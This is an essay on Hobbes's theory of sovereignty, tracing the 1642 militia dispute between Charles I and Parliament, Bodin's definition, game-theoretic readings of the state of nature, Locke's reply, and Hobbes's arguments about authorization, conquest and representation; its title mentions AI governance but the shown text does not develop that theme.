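# Hobbes on sovereignty: the monopoly of force, its accountability, and the governance of advanced AI

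## Hobbes, the English Civil War and the meaning of sovereignty

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) was an English philosopher who argued that people can live in peace only under a sovereign, meaning one person or one assembly that holds final authority in the state, commands all its organised force and answers to none of its subjects. He set out the argument most fully in *Leviathan* (1651), whose title is the name of a sea monster in the Book of Job and was his term for the state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, later philosophers adopted much of his method, which was to ask what arrangements free and equal people would agree to, but have mostly argued against his conclusion. Since about 2023, scholars and commentators have returned to his framing to ask who should command advanced AI.

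The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hobbes* explains that Hobbes believed he had founded a science of politics and could prove its conclusions the way a geometer proves a theorem. He argued that people with no common power over them fall into war, out of competition, fear and pride, and that almost any government is better than that. But he thought every government short of an absolute one tends to break down into civil war, so people have reason to submit to an absolute government and to go on submitting to it. Hobbes has to show that limited governments do not last, because a reader can grant that civil war is worse than nearly any government and still prefer a limited one if it lasts.

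Hobbes had already made much of this case in *De Cive* (1642), where subjects give up their rights in the sovereign's favour. In *Leviathan* they also authorize him, meaning that each agrees to accept as his own whatever the sovereign does. Between the two books, England went through the kind of collapse Hobbes was writing about.

### The quarrel over the militia

Charles I and his Parliament first quarrelled over money. When Parliament refused him funds for war in 1626, he made individual subjects lend to the crown and claimed a right to imprison people outside the law, which left many of his subjects doubting his word. Hobbes took the King's side early. In 1628 he published a translation of Thucydides, the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta, partly to warn about what demagogues can do with a crowd.

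By 1642 the dispute between Charles I and Parliament had moved from money to control of soldiers. England had no standing army, only county militias commanded by noblemen, called lieutenants, whom the King chose. In February, citing a rebellion in Ireland and what it believed was a Catholic plot against the House of Commons, Parliament drafted an order that put the militia under lieutenants of its own choosing. The draft was still written in the King's name, and the lieutenants were to take directions by his authority, as communicated by the two Houses. Charles replied, and the Houses voted that his answer was a refusal. On 5 March they adopted the order without him, as Parliament's *Militia Ordinance*, and cut both references to his authority. The lieutenants could now call up every man fit for war in their counties, arm and train them, appoint and remove officers, and lead the men anywhere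 in England or Wales against rebellion or invasion, on directions from the Lords and Commons.

Charles replied from York on 27 May with *The King's Proclamation condemning the Militia Ordinance*. He forbade the trained bands, the drilled part of the militia, to muster on any order of Parliament to which he had not consented. He cited a statute of Edward I under which the restraint of armed force belonged to the king. On 6 June, in Parliament's *Declaration of the Houses in Defence of the Militia Ordinance*, the Lords and Commons answered that the old statute concerned men who came armed to Parliament. They argued that the question now was whether the two Houses could provide for the kingdom's safety if a king refused to. They declared his proclamation void. Each side promised, in almost identical sentences, to proceed against the other's followers as "violators of the laws and disturbers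 of the peace".

Five days later Charles revived the commission of array, an older instrument by which a king ordered named noblemen and gentlemen to muster the men of their county. John Rushworth's *Historical Collections* includes the commission for Leicestershire and the dispute that followed. On 18 June the Houses voted it illegal and called anyone who carried it out a betrayer of the liberty of the subject. On 20 June Charles proclaimed it lawful and described the power to issue it as "inseparable from our Crown".

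A man in the Leicestershire trained band that month could expect two sets of officers to call him out, and each had threatened to punish him for obeying the other. Charles complained that the Houses had acted without the opinion of the judges. The Houses held that Parliament was the highest court in the kingdom, above any judge the King might consult. The man therefore had no tribunal accepted by both sides that could tell him whom to obey. Rushworth records that the men acting under the two commands had "many Bickerings one with another", and by the end of the summer the country was at war.

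In the second part of *Leviathan*, Hobbes wrote that the people would never have divided into armies if most of England had not come to believe that the powers of government were divided between the King, the Lords and the Commons. The papers of 1642 partly support him. By the summer each side wanted sole control of the militia, and the old arrangement had no rule for deciding who should have it when King and Houses disagreed. But English kings had governed alongside parliaments for more than three centuries, and the arrangement had held for most of that time, so this belief alone can hardly explain the war. The Houses had also stopped trusting Charles I with an army.

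### Sovereignty in Bodin and in Hobbes

Both sides called the King sovereign, a word the French jurist Jean Bodin (c. 1529–1596) had defined fairly recently. He published his *Six Books of the Commonwealth* in 1576, during the wars between French Catholics and Protestants. He was convinced that only a prince with absolute and indivisible power could restore peace, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Bodin*.

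Bodin defined sovereignty as the "absolute and perpetual power vested in a commonwealth". By perpetual he meant that the holder has the power for life and in his own right. A Roman dictator could govern as he pleased during his term, but he became a subject again when it ended, so he had only been exercising somebody else's power. By absolute Bodin meant that the holder takes commands from no one and makes law for everyone, without needing the consent of any superior, equal or inferior. He thought that this power to make law contained all the others, including the powers to wage war and make peace, appoint the highest officers of state, hear final appeals, coin money and levy taxes. But he also thought that the laws of God and nature bound the prince, as did the prince's own contracts with his subjects, and that the prince could not take their property without just cause.

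Bodin had concluded that England's Parliament had no independent power to command, because it could not meet unless the king summoned it and it proceeded by petition once it had met. On that reading, the militia belonged to Charles. But that reading rests on custom, which the Houses had just broken by issuing commands and mustering troops against the King's express will.

Hobbes had an argument for people who no longer agreed about the custom. The encyclopedia article *The Six Books of the Republic* notes that Bodin based the state on neither a social contract nor a state of nature, meaning the condition of people with no common authority able to settle their disputes and enforce the outcome. Hobbes used both. Every individual covenants with every other to give up the right of governing himself to one man or one assembly, on condition that the others do the same. A covenant, for Hobbes, is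 an agreement in which at least one party has to trust another to perform later. The sovereign receives his power from this agreement among other people and promises nothing himself. Hobbes adds that the sovereign could not have contracted with the people as a body, because until they have a sovereign they are only a multitude of separate persons.

Hobbes closed a gap that Bodin had left. Bodin held that the subject owes obedience and the sovereign owes justice and protection in return, and that a people could hand over its power much as an owner gives away property. He insisted that a true gift has no conditions, but a people that once owned the power may still claim that it attached some, and a prince bound by contracts can break them. In Hobbes's version, no one owned the power before the sovereign, so there is no earlier owner with terms to enforce.

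Hobbes also shifted the emphasis from law to arms. He kept lawmaking on his list of sovereign rights, but he wrote that command of the militia is enough by itself to make its holder sovereign, since nobody can rely on a covenant that is not backed by force. His sovereign holds something close to what the sociologist Max Weber later called the state's monopoly of legitimate physical force.

### Power, right, authority and legitimacy

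That remark about the militia is harder to apply to 1642 than it looks, because "command" has several meanings and the war separated them.

Power is the ability to make armed men turn out and obey. In the summer of 1642 Charles had little power over the militia. His attempts to use the existing system largely failed, according to the abstract of an Oxford thesis, *The Royalist Army in the First Civil War*, and loyal nobles and gentry recruited volunteer regiments for him instead. Sir John Hotham, whom the Houses had put in charge of Hull, had power there whatever the law was.

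A right to the militia is a right to command it, which a person can have even if nobody obeys him. If Charles read the statute of Edward I correctly, he had this right even when soldiers did not obey him. Hobbes thought Charles had the right, and wrote of a king who held the sovereignty by a descent of six hundred years. But if command of the militia makes a man sovereign, and command means that soldiers actually obey, then a king who loses his soldiers also loses his title, whatever his descent. Hobbes addresses this problem by tying obedience to protection. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, the subject's obligation ends when the sovereign can no longer protect him. This lets right follow power after some delay, but it also leaves each subject to judge when protection has failed, which is awkward for a theory of absolute rule.

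Authority is the standing to give a binding order, and people often hold it on behalf of someone else. A militia captain in Berkshire had his from the Earl of Holland, who had his from the two Houses of Parliament. The source of the Houses' own authority was harder to establish. In the February draft, it came from the King. The Houses later cut his name but still did not claim to act without him. In June, Parliament argued that a king does justice through his courts, that a judgment against his personal wishes is still his judgment, and that the same holds for what Parliament orders in his name. The Houses were claiming the King's authority against the King's person. Hobbes thought this absurd because it gives the same people two representatives, each able to contradict the other.

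Legitimacy is the hardest of the four to define because it has two senses. It can mean that rule is in fact rightful or that people accept it as rightful, and a government can easily have one without the other. The Parliamentarians won the war, tried and executed Charles, and set up a republic. That republic ultimately depended on Oliver Cromwell's army, and many people thought it lacked legitimacy, according to the introduction to Hanover College's excerpts from *Leviathan*. It had power but not enough acceptance, and whether it was rightful depends on the test. Hobbes's test is whether a government can protect those who have consented to obey it, however it came to power, so a conqueror can pass as well as a ruler whom the people chose. *Leviathan* appeared two years after the execution, and a royalist reader could have found that test alarming.

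### Accountability

Accountability is a duty to explain one's use of power to someone who can judge it and impose a consequence. None of the four words above specifies whether a ruler has this duty. A description of accountability in a particular case has to include who answers, to whom, for what, and what happens if the answer is inadequate.

The orders of 1642 repeatedly required accountability in this sense. Under the *Militia Ordinance*, anyone who disobeyed was to answer to the Lords and Commons for "neglect and contempt", and they would decide the penalty. Charles wanted his Leicestershire commissioners to give a full and speedy account of all that they did, and he reminded ordinary men that a statute of Philip and Mary set penalties for missing a muster. In every instance people answered to someone above them, soldiers to their officers and officers to whoever had appointed them.

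Accountability stopped at the top. The Houses of Parliament described protection as a trust that the King was "tied to perform", and they took on the job of stepping in when he neglected it. They named nobody who could step in if they neglected it themselves, and their Ordinance was to last until both Houses decided otherwise. Charles warned that submitting to it would expose his subjects to arbitrary government. He promised to rule by the known laws but named nobody who could hold him to that promise. Bodin had faced the same problem and answered that God judges the prince as the prince judges his magistrates.

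Hobbes denied that any subject could judge the sovereign. His sovereign has made no covenant with his subjects and so cannot break one. Every subject is the author of the sovereign's acts, so a subject who accuses him of injustice accuses himself, and a subject who punishes him punishes another man for acts that are the subject's own. Hobbes admitted that a sovereign may do wrong, which he called "iniquity", but denied that this gives any subject a complaint against him. If some subjects claimed that the sovereign had broken a condition, and he or others disagreed, there would be "no judge to decide the controversy". They would have to settle it by force, the situation the trained bands of Leicestershire faced in June 1642.

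Hobbes anticipated the objection that this leaves people exposed to the appetites of whoever holds such unlimited power. He replied first that the worst a government does to its people in general is barely noticeable beside a civil war. His second reply was that a ruler has little to gain from hurting his subjects, because his own strength and glory consist in their vigour, and no king can be rich or secure if his people are too poor or too weak to fight for him. Under the first reply, subjects must put up with a ruler who answers to nobody. The second offers them some protection, but it depends on the ruler's need of them, and they cannot invoke it against a ruler who misjudges his interest or stops needing them. The King and the Houses had each wanted more assurance than that from the other, and they went to war without finding a way to get it. The question remains whether people who have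 no force of their own can make the holder of all force answer to them.

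## Why people without a common power end up at war

Hobbes's case for putting up with a ruler who answers to nobody depends on what he thinks happens to people who have no ruler at all. He sets this out in chapters 13 to 15 of *Leviathan*, and Hobbes needs six premises for it:

1. Equality: people are near enough equal in strength that the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger.
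2. Competition: two people sometimes want a thing that they cannot both have. Each has about as good a hope of getting it as the other, so they become enemies.
3. Diffidence, which is Hobbes's word for fear of attack: nobody can count on being left alone, so the safest course is to strike first and to go on subduing people until nobody left is strong enough to be a danger.
4. Glory: people want others to value them as highly as they value themselves, and they will fight over "a word, a smile, a different opinion".
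5. The right of nature: everyone is free to do whatever he thinks will preserve his own life.
6. Private judgment: each person decides for himself what his safety requires, because nobody else has the authority to decide it.

Almost anything might be useful against an enemy, so Hobbes concludes that without a common power everyone has a right to everything, even to another person's body. Nobody can act unjustly either, because there is no law to break.

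Hobbes's premises do not all matter equally to his argument. He describes a man who plants, sows and builds on a good piece of land. Others join forces to take his crop, and perhaps his life or liberty, and then face the same danger from the next invaders. Nobody in the example has to be cruel or vain. Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, argues that competition and the need to strike first are enough to produce the war, and that glory only makes it worse. Hobbes mentions people who enjoy conquest for its own sake, whom later writers call dominators, only after explaining why a moderate person would attack, and he introduces them with the word "also". Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, read the passage in the same order. They give glory a larger part, because even a modest person needs a reputation for strength if looking weak invites attack.

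Competition seems to require scarce goods, but Eggers replies that they need to be scarce only in some places or at some times. People in the state of nature may often want different things, or quarrel over things they could do without, as long as they sometimes compete for something that both sides need to survive. Scarcity and fear can then make each other worse, since people plant less when they expect to lose the crop, which leaves less food the next year.

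Hobbes considers people to be at war for as long as they know that others are ready to fight and have no assurance that they will not, even if no one is fighting. He compares war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. By this definition, the militiamen of Leicestershire were at war in June 1642, before the armies had met in battle. A farmer in this condition might go for years without a raid and still see no point in planting an orchard. Hobbes argues that such insecurity leads to a life without farming, trade, building or learning, which he calls "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

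Hobbes asks a reader who doubts this argument to look at his own habits. Even in a country with laws and officers, the reader arms himself for a journey, locks his doors at night and locks his chests against his own household. A locked door shows only that its owner fears a few people and cannot tell who they are, but that is enough for Hobbes's argument.

### The laws of nature and the Foole

Fear of death and the wish for a comfortable life incline people to peace. Hobbes thinks anyone can work out the terms by reasoning, and he calls these terms laws of nature. People should seek peace as long as they have any hope of getting it, and otherwise use every advantage of war. They should give up their right to everything if others will do the same, and keep only as much liberty against others as they would allow others against them. They should keep their covenants. The other laws include showing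 gratitude, pardoning others, treating them as equals and taking disputes to an arbitrator who has no stake in the result. Hobbes sums up the laws by saying that nobody should do to another what he would not want done to himself.

Hobbes holds that the laws of nature always bind in conscience but not always in action. Everyone must sincerely want people to live by them, but a man who is modest and keeps his promises where nobody else does "should but make himself a prey to others", which defeats the laws' purpose of keeping him alive. For the same reason, a covenant to be performed later by both sides is void in the state of nature as soon as either reasonably suspects the other. Whoever performs first has only the other's word to rely on. Such covenants need a power that can make the punishment for breaking them greater than the expected gain.

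But if one side has already performed, Hobbes thinks the other is bound even without a ruler. A prisoner of war whose captor frees him on a promise of ransom has to pay it. The "Foole" objects to this. Hobbes takes the name from the psalm in which the fool says in his heart that there is no God, and his Foole adds that there is no justice. The Foole accepts that people make covenants and call it unjust to break them, but he cannot see why he should keep one when he would gain by breaking it, especially if he would gain a kingdom and no one could then punish him.

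Hobbes gives the Foole two answers. First, whether a choice is reasonable depends on what a person could foresee when he made it, so a Foole who profits from breaking a covenant may only have been lucky. Second, nobody survives a war of all against all without allies. A man who thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can join them and stay only while they misjudge him, and he cannot sensibly stake his life on other people's mistakes. A rebel who hopes to win a kingdom has no good reason to expect success, and if he does succeed, he teaches others to do the same to him.

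Hobbes's answer to the Foole works well against an open or habitual cheat. It is much weaker against someone who cheats once, in secret, with good reason to think that nobody will find out, because it relies on the likelihood of being caught. The answer also suggests that the state of nature is less hopeless than Hobbes claimed. If the need for allies makes it sensible to keep agreements even during a war, then people without a sovereign can form lasting groups.

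### Two games

Since the 1960s, philosophers have restated Hobbes's argument in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Suppose two farmers live on opposite sides of a stream, and each must choose whether to keep the peace or attack before he knows what the other will do. The table shows one farmer's payoffs in two versions of the game, where higher numbers are better for him. The other farmer's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

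| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 3 | 4 |
| He attacks and the other keeps the peace | 4 | 3 |
| He keeps the peace and the other attacks | 0 | 0 |
| Both attack | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each farmer does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 4 instead of 3 against a peaceful neighbour, and 1 instead of 0 against an attacker. So both attack and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. A sovereign can change this by punishing attackers. Attacking gains a farmer exactly 1 in either case, so peace becomes the better choice if the expected penalty (its size multiplied by the chance of suffering it) is above 1. If the sovereign catches one attacker in ten, the penalty has to be above 10.

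Schaefer and Sohn report that David Gauthier defended this reading in 1969 and compared the state of nature to the problem of international disarmament. The reading implies that the sovereign must be strong and must always watch closely or punish harshly, because neither farmer has any reason of his own to leave the other alone. But it fits Hobbes's text badly. It assumes that everyone would rather attack a peaceful neighbour than live at peace with him, whereas Hobbes says that some people "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds". Fear also plays no part in this explanation of war, since a farmer in this game would attack even if he were certain that his neighbour was harmless.

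The farmers in the assurance game prefer peace and attack only out of distrust. Suppose one farmer believes the other will keep the peace with probability *q*. Keeping the peace is then worth 4*q* to him, and attacking is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. Peace is the better choice only if *q* is above one half. Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, supports this reading by citing the order of the laws of nature. Hobbes first tells people to lay down their rights if others will, and then tells them to keep their covenants. Moehler infers that people leaving the state of nature lack assurance about one another, and that the temptation to cheat becomes the problem once society exists.

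A sovereign needs to do less for these farmers. An expected penalty of half a point lowers the trust each needs from 50% to 25%, and a public announcement that both could believe might work as well. Moehler, however, thinks the sovereign must always punish a Foole who defects once society is established, by expelling him or even taking his life.

Schaefer and Sohn object that the assurance game does not lead to war. Mutual peace is stable, since neither farmer gains by attacking if the other does not. Two people who could talk across the stream might settle on it. Eggers answers that one of the possible outcomes is death, and that frightened people choose whatever rules out the worst. If a farmer who keeps the peace and is attacked gets −8 instead of 0, he needs to be more than 90% sure that his neighbour will keep the peace before it is worth the risk. Eggers also thinks no single game is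 enough, because Hobbes's moderates and dominators want different things and a moderate often cannot tell which he has met. If more than one stranger in ten is a dominator, a moderate who needs 90% assurance will attack strangers even if he trusts every other moderate completely.

Hun Chung reached a similar result in 2015 with a model in which people revise their beliefs about whom they are facing. According to Schaefer and Sohn, war follows in his model if there are enough dominators, and fewer are needed the more people value their lives. For war to follow without any dominators, Chung has to let the value of life rise without limit. Schaefer and Sohn point out that Hobbes thought pain could lead people to count death among the goods.

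### Repeated dealings

Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton, who both published books on Hobbes in 1986, read the state of nature as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two farmers on the same stream, for example, will usually meet again. Suppose that each keeps the peace until the other attacks, and never trusts him again afterwards. An attacker then gains one point today but loses two at every later meeting. Keeping the peace is the better choice, even without a sovereign, as long as the chance of another meeting after each one is greater than one in three.

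As Moehler notes, Kavka also doubted that striking first is always the safest course, because a person who does it shows everyone how dangerous he is and becomes the first they will want to get rid of. Kavka still concluded that anarchy leads to a war of nearly all against all. But if fear of reprisal already restrains people to some extent, a sovereign only has to supply the remaining restraint, mostly in dealings between strangers or over prizes large enough to make one betrayal worthwhile.

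Hampton argued that war breaks out because many people are short-sighted. Some do not realise that they will meet again and others do not care, so they take the immediate gain, and prudent people who cannot tell who they are attack in self-defence. She thought that choosing a ruler was easier than keeping the peace without one, because each person would like to rule but would rather have somebody else rule than nobody. She also argued that these people do not need an absolute sovereign. Zenzinger, reviewing her book in *Critical Notice*, points out that she needs enough short-sighted people to cause a war and enough prudent ones to set up a government and control the others, and he doubts she has shown that both conditions can hold at once. Neither Hampton nor Kavka keeps closely to what Hobbes wrote. Piirimäe, in *Conflict in Leviathan* (2006), observes that Kavka called his own account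 "Hobbesian" for that reason, and that Hampton ended up discussing what Hobbes "meant to say".

Hobbes's best reply to both is that a man cannot retaliate once his neighbour has killed him. Reprisal deters only if the victim survives or has friends who will act for him, and in the state of nature people have to find out who is stronger by fighting. Repeated meetings do not guarantee peace anyway. If both farmers know which meeting will be the last, each has reason to attack then, so neither gains future peace by holding back at the meeting before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting. If there is no known end, lasting peace and lasting war can both be stable.

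In *War or peace?* (2006), Vanderschraaf simulated people who know little about one another and change their behaviour as they learn. Some populations settled into peace and others into war, depending on how they began. A small percentage of dominators could be enough to cause war, but his model produces no war without them. Schaefer and Sohn get war without dominators by assuming that people care how much they have compared with others and do not know how much others care. These results suggest that peace among strangers is fragile. Hobbes claimed to have proved that it is impossible, but a repeated game supports that conclusion only if the modeller builds in a good deal of distrust.

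### Families, stateless societies and Locke

The farmers so far have been alone, but almost nobody is. Hobbes holds that children owe obedience to the parents who raised them, so families would exist in the state of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that friendship, clan and shared religion would tie people together. Hobbes accepts that there would be families but says that they fight too, and that where people have lived in small families, robbing one another has been an honourable trade. A small group gives little safety because a few extra men on the other side can decide the fight. A large crowd is no safer if everyone follows his own opinion, and even people who united to win a war fall out once it is over.

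This moves the war from individuals to groups, but it does not show that life inside a group is miserable. Hobbes himself says that kings are always in a posture of war towards one another, but that their subjects are spared the misery of individuals at war because the kings protect their industry. A large enough clan might protect its members' work in the same way. His best answer, which needs evidence, is that a clan can do this for long only if someone in it settles disputes and enforces the decisions, which would already make it a small commonwealth.

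Hobbes had very little evidence for his account of life without government. He wrote that "the savage people in many places of America" had no government beyond small families and lived in the brutish manner he described. In *Myths about the State of Nature and the Reality of Stateless Societies*, the philosopher Karl Widerquist defines the Hobbesian hypothesis as the claim that all people are better off under a state than they would be outside one. He argues that most social contract theories need this premise, that it is an empirical claim about every stateless society, and that what anthropologists know of small stateless societies gives enough reason to doubt it. In *Prehistoric Myths in Modern Political Philosophy* (2017), Widerquist and the anthropologist Grant McCall trace the hypothesis to a colonial prejudice and devote a chapter to testing the claim about violence. In *Socio Economic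 Inequality in the Pleistocene and the Present* (2024), they summarise their finding that life in most small stateless societies is not as horrible as philosophers have often claimed.

The hypothesis is easier to refute than to defend because it covers everybody. It is false if the poorest people in some states live worse than people in some stateless bands, however well everyone else does. A low rate of killing would not by itself show that a band was at peace in Hobbes's sense, since he defined war as a readiness to fight. But he also said that this readiness leaves people in continual fear and without any society, so a stateless people with a settled common life would be a counterexample to that claim.

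Hobbes could give up his American example and keep most of his argument. He doubted that the whole world had ever been in a state of nature at once, and he told readers to look instead at what happens when people who have lived under a peaceful government fall into civil war. Members of a small band know one another and meet every day, so they have good reason to trust one another. The people of a collapsing state are mostly strangers, with property to lose and weapons left over from the government, and they cannot easily go back to living in bands. This is a good reply, and Hobbes's argument is more convincing as a warning about collapse than as a description of early humanity. But a warning about collapse applies less generally, because it gives people who live tolerably without a state no reason to submit to one.

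John Locke, writing a generation after Hobbes, thought the state of nature inconvenient but not a state of war. In his *Second Treatise of Government*, people have duties to one another under a law of nature that reason can discover, and each may punish those who break it. Hobbes also thought reason could discover such a law, but he would reply that people who agree on the law still disagree about who broke it, and that nobody is a fit judge in his own cause. Locke conceded that self-love makes people partial in their own cases, and he thought civil government the proper remedy. Part of the dispute is about words, since Locke would describe people as at peace if they mostly behave well, while Hobbes would say they are at war if they have no assurance that others will continue to do so.

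Hobbes and Locke disagree more seriously about absolute rule. Locke held that the state of nature was better than subjection to an absolute ruler's arbitrary power, and Hobbes's six premises do not settle which is worse. An expected penalty above 1 would keep the two farmers from attacking each other whether or not anyone could punish the ruler who imposed it.

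## Why Hobbes's sovereign is absolute and answers to no subject

The two farmers on the stream need a ruler who can punish an attacker, and Hobbes thinks no court should be able to remove him, for two reasons. First, people who set up a ruler make his acts their own, so they have no standing to complain of them. Second, a government that shares its powers, or accepts limits on them, will sooner or later break down into war. Hobbes gives the first argument, his theory of authorization, in chapters 16 to 20 of *Leviathan*. He begins the second in chapter 18 and continues it in chapters 26 and 29.

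### Authors and actors

In chapter 16, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, Hobbes borrows his terms from the theatre. *Persona* was the Latin word for a stage mask, and he uses "person" for anyone whose words and actions count either as his own or as someone else's. If the man being represented accepts them as his own, he is the author and his representative is the actor. Authority is the right to do an act, which the actor gets from the author. A merchant who sends an agent to buy wool must pay for it as if he had made the bargain himself. He owes nothing for a ship the agent bought without his permission, because an actor's covenant binds the author only as far as the commission goes.

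Hobbes holds that a crowd becomes one person only because one representative acts for all of it, and that each member must authorize that representative separately. If the members give him authority "without stint", they own everything he does, but if they limit it, they own only what they authorized him to do. So representation alone does not make the sovereign's power absolute, and Hobbes has to explain why people should not limit the authority they give him.

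Quentin Skinner's *Hobbes on Persons, Authors and Representatives* (2007), in a collection edited by Patricia Springborg, notes that the 1651 chapter has no counterpart in the earlier versions of Hobbes's political theory. In those versions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whatever the sovereign did was his own act and moral responsibility. A subject who called it unjust might have been disobedient, but only in *Leviathan* would he also be contradicting himself.

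The new theory also let Hobbes reclaim the word "representative" from Parliament for the King. He complains in chapter 19 that everyone called Charles I sovereign but nobody considered him the people's representative. They used that title for the men the people sent, at the King's command, to bring petitions and give advice. Hobbes thinks these men could represent the people only for the limited purposes that the King allowed.

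### The covenant and the people who voted against it

Each party to the covenant in chapter 17 of *Leviathan* addresses the other as "thou". Hobbes seldom uses the word in the book, and Jonathan Bennett, who put *Leviathan* into modern English, thinks Hobbes used it here to stress that one individual is making the promise to another.

To found a state, everyone first agrees with everyone else to accept whatever ruler the majority chooses, and then they vote. If sixty of a hundred villagers vote for one man and forty for another, Hobbes says the forty must accept the winner because, by joining the meeting, they tacitly agreed to abide by its decision. Bennett's version, which sometimes follows the Latin text, adds that the meeting would otherwise have been pointless, since they all came for a peace that has to cover all of them.

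A villager who stayed home from the meeting that founded the commonwealth agreed to nothing. Hobbes answers that he must either submit or remain in the condition of war, where anybody may destroy him without injustice. That gives him a good reason to submit, but it does not show that he has already promised to. If he gives in because a hundred neighbours could kill him, he is like a man who surrenders to an army. Most subjects are in the villager's position, since few people have ever attended such a meeting.

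It is also unclear how the covenant can bind anyone. Hobbes himself says that suspicion voids such a promise unless some power can enforce it, and no such power exists at the founding. He could reply that the villagers carry out their promise at once, by giving up their rights and voting. But the man they elect has no soldiers until some of them obey him, and each will obey only if he expects the others to. The first sovereign's power therefore initially depends on what people believe about one another, because he cannot yet force them to obey.

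In chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, Hobbes considers whether the sovereign could make a separate promise to each subject. Suppose the king promises every villager to take no more than a tenth of his crop, and then takes a fifth. Hobbes answers that the villager has authorized everything the king does, so the villager himself took the fifth, and nobody has broken a promise to him. This argument assumes what it needs to prove, that the villager gave the king unlimited authority. If he had authorized the king to take only a tenth, then by the rule in chapter 16 the rest of the taking would not be the villager's act.

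Hobbes's case depends mainly on his other argument, that no judge could settle a dispute over whether the sovereign had broken a covenant. He adds that nobody imagines the people of Rome made a covenant with the Romans and could lose power by breaking it. He says people view kings differently because of the ambition of men who hope for seats in an assembly. But subjects have a better reason than ambition to want conditions from a king, because they cannot vote on their complaints as they could in an assembly open to everyone.

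The formula in chapter 17 seems to contain one limit. Subjects accept as their own what the sovereign does "in those things which concern the common peace and safety", which might exclude his private feuds, for example. But subjects cannot invoke this limit against him. Hobbes argues that whoever has a right to an end has a right to the means, so the sovereign also judges what peace requires, including which opinions people may teach and which books they may publish.

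Subjects who depose their sovereign act unjustly for two further reasons. They break their promise to one another, which would wrong even a single dissenter. They also take back the authority they gave away. The second reason matters more, because people can usually release one another from a mutual promise, so the first alone would let a unanimous people dismiss their king. In the second part of *Leviathan*, *Of Common-Wealth*, Hobbes even says that a sovereign may have a subject put to death without either wronging the other, though Hobbes allows that the condemned man may resist.

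### Sovereignty by conquest

Most rulers in history got their power by force or inherited it from someone who did. Hobbes argues in chapter 20 of *Leviathan* that a conqueror has the same rights as an elected sovereign. He reasons that people choose a ruler because they fear one another and surrender to a conqueror because they fear him, so if fear made a covenant void, neither covenant would bind anybody. Promises that a robber extorts inside a commonwealth are void only because the law does not allow them.

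For Hobbes, a conqueror's right comes from the conquered people's promise to obey, not from victory. A prisoner in chains owes his captor nothing, and Hobbes says the prisoner may justly break out and kill him. The prisoner becomes obliged when the captor grants him life and bodily liberty and he promises obedience in return. A king who rules one nation by election and another by conquest may not demand more from the conquered one, because both have authorized him to the same extent. Noel Malcolm (2016), in *Thomas Hobbes*, rejects the old charge that Hobbes simply turned might into right, and the example of the chained prisoner supports his view.

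But the source of the fear does seem to matter. If a patient agrees to an amputation because he is afraid of dying, his surgeon can rely on that decision. If the surgeon had poisoned the leg, most people would give the patient's consent much less weight. Hobbes can answer consistently that both patients preferred the operation to death, but then consent requires very little. A man who submits at swordpoint has shown that he wants to live, which hardly makes him the author of whatever his conqueror does next year. If authorization requires so little after a conquest, it cannot add much to the standing of an elected sovereign either.

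Hoye (2024), in *Sovereignty as a Vocation in Hobbes's Leviathan*, objects to treating the two foundings as the same. People who institute a sovereign fear everyone except the man they choose, and Hoye thinks Hobbes expected that man to have earned their trust by his character. This difference may help explain how the villagers' candidate gets his first soldiers, but it does not change what he may do once he has them, since Hobbes says plainly that the rights and consequences of sovereignty are the same in both cases.

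### Whether such a sovereign represents anyone

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin objected in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that Hobbes had emptied the word "representation" of its meaning. Hobbes defines representation by an initial transaction, after which the representative holds complete power forever, need not consult the people he represents and owes them no duty they can claim. A merchant can ask his agent for accounts, dismiss him and sue him, but Hobbes's subject can do none of this to the sovereign, so the comparison with an agent fails just where it would have protected the subject. Pitkin did not think answerability was enough by itself, since a representative who faces judgment at the end may still have done nothing for anyone in the meantime.

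Hobbes could reply that some representatives take no instructions. In chapter 16 he mentions guardians who act for children and for people who have lost their reason. But he also says that when these people recover their reason, they count as authors only of those actions of the guardian that they then judge reasonable. Hobbes therefore lets a recovered madman review what his guardian did, but doesn't let a subject who was sane all along review what his sovereign did. The idea of representation doesn't justify treating the sane man worse, so Hobbes has to justify it by the danger of letting subjects judge.

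In a 1999 article, Skinner argued that the sovereign represents the state, an artificial person distinct from both the ruler and the ruled. The sovereign cannot represent the crowd as a body, because the crowd is not one person until he represents it. The political theorist David Runciman replied in 2000 that the state is better described as a person by fiction, like the bridge in chapter 16, which cannot authorize anyone but can have an overseer who acts in its name. On either reading, the state can outlive every king who speaks for it, and a debt that a king contracts for it remains the state's debt when he dies.

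This reading gives Hobbes a way to describe misrule. He says that a monarch has a natural person as well as a public one, and will usually put his family and friends first when the interests of the two conflict. A king who spends the treasury on a favourite can then be failing the state in whose name he holds it. But the state cannot complain, because, as Hobbes puts it in chapter 26, *Of Civil Laws*, the commonwealth can act only through its representative, who in this case is the same king.

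The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a passage in chapter 42 where Hobbes says that what a subject does purely in obedience, without approving of it, is the sovereign's action and not his own. Hobbes wanted Christians to feel that they could obey a sinful order without answering to God for it. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that subjects own everything the sovereign does. One way to do so is to say that owning an act, in Hobbes's sense, does not make a person responsible for it. Authorization is then only a promise not to complain. Hobbes thinks subjects should make that promise without conditions because a government under conditions, or one that shares its powers, cannot keep the peace.

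### Why one holder must have all the powers

Hobbes sorts the powers of government by asking whether a sovereign who gave one away could still protect his subjects. The sovereign could give away the right to coin money, which Bodin had listed among the powers of a sovereign, or the right to manage the estates of orphaned heirs. But if he gives away the militia, nobody carries out his judges' sentences. If he keeps the militia but gives away the power to tax, he cannot pay his soldiers. If he gives away control of doctrine, preachers can frighten his soldiers into rebellion with talk of spirits. And if he cannot make law, his judges have no common rules of property to apply.

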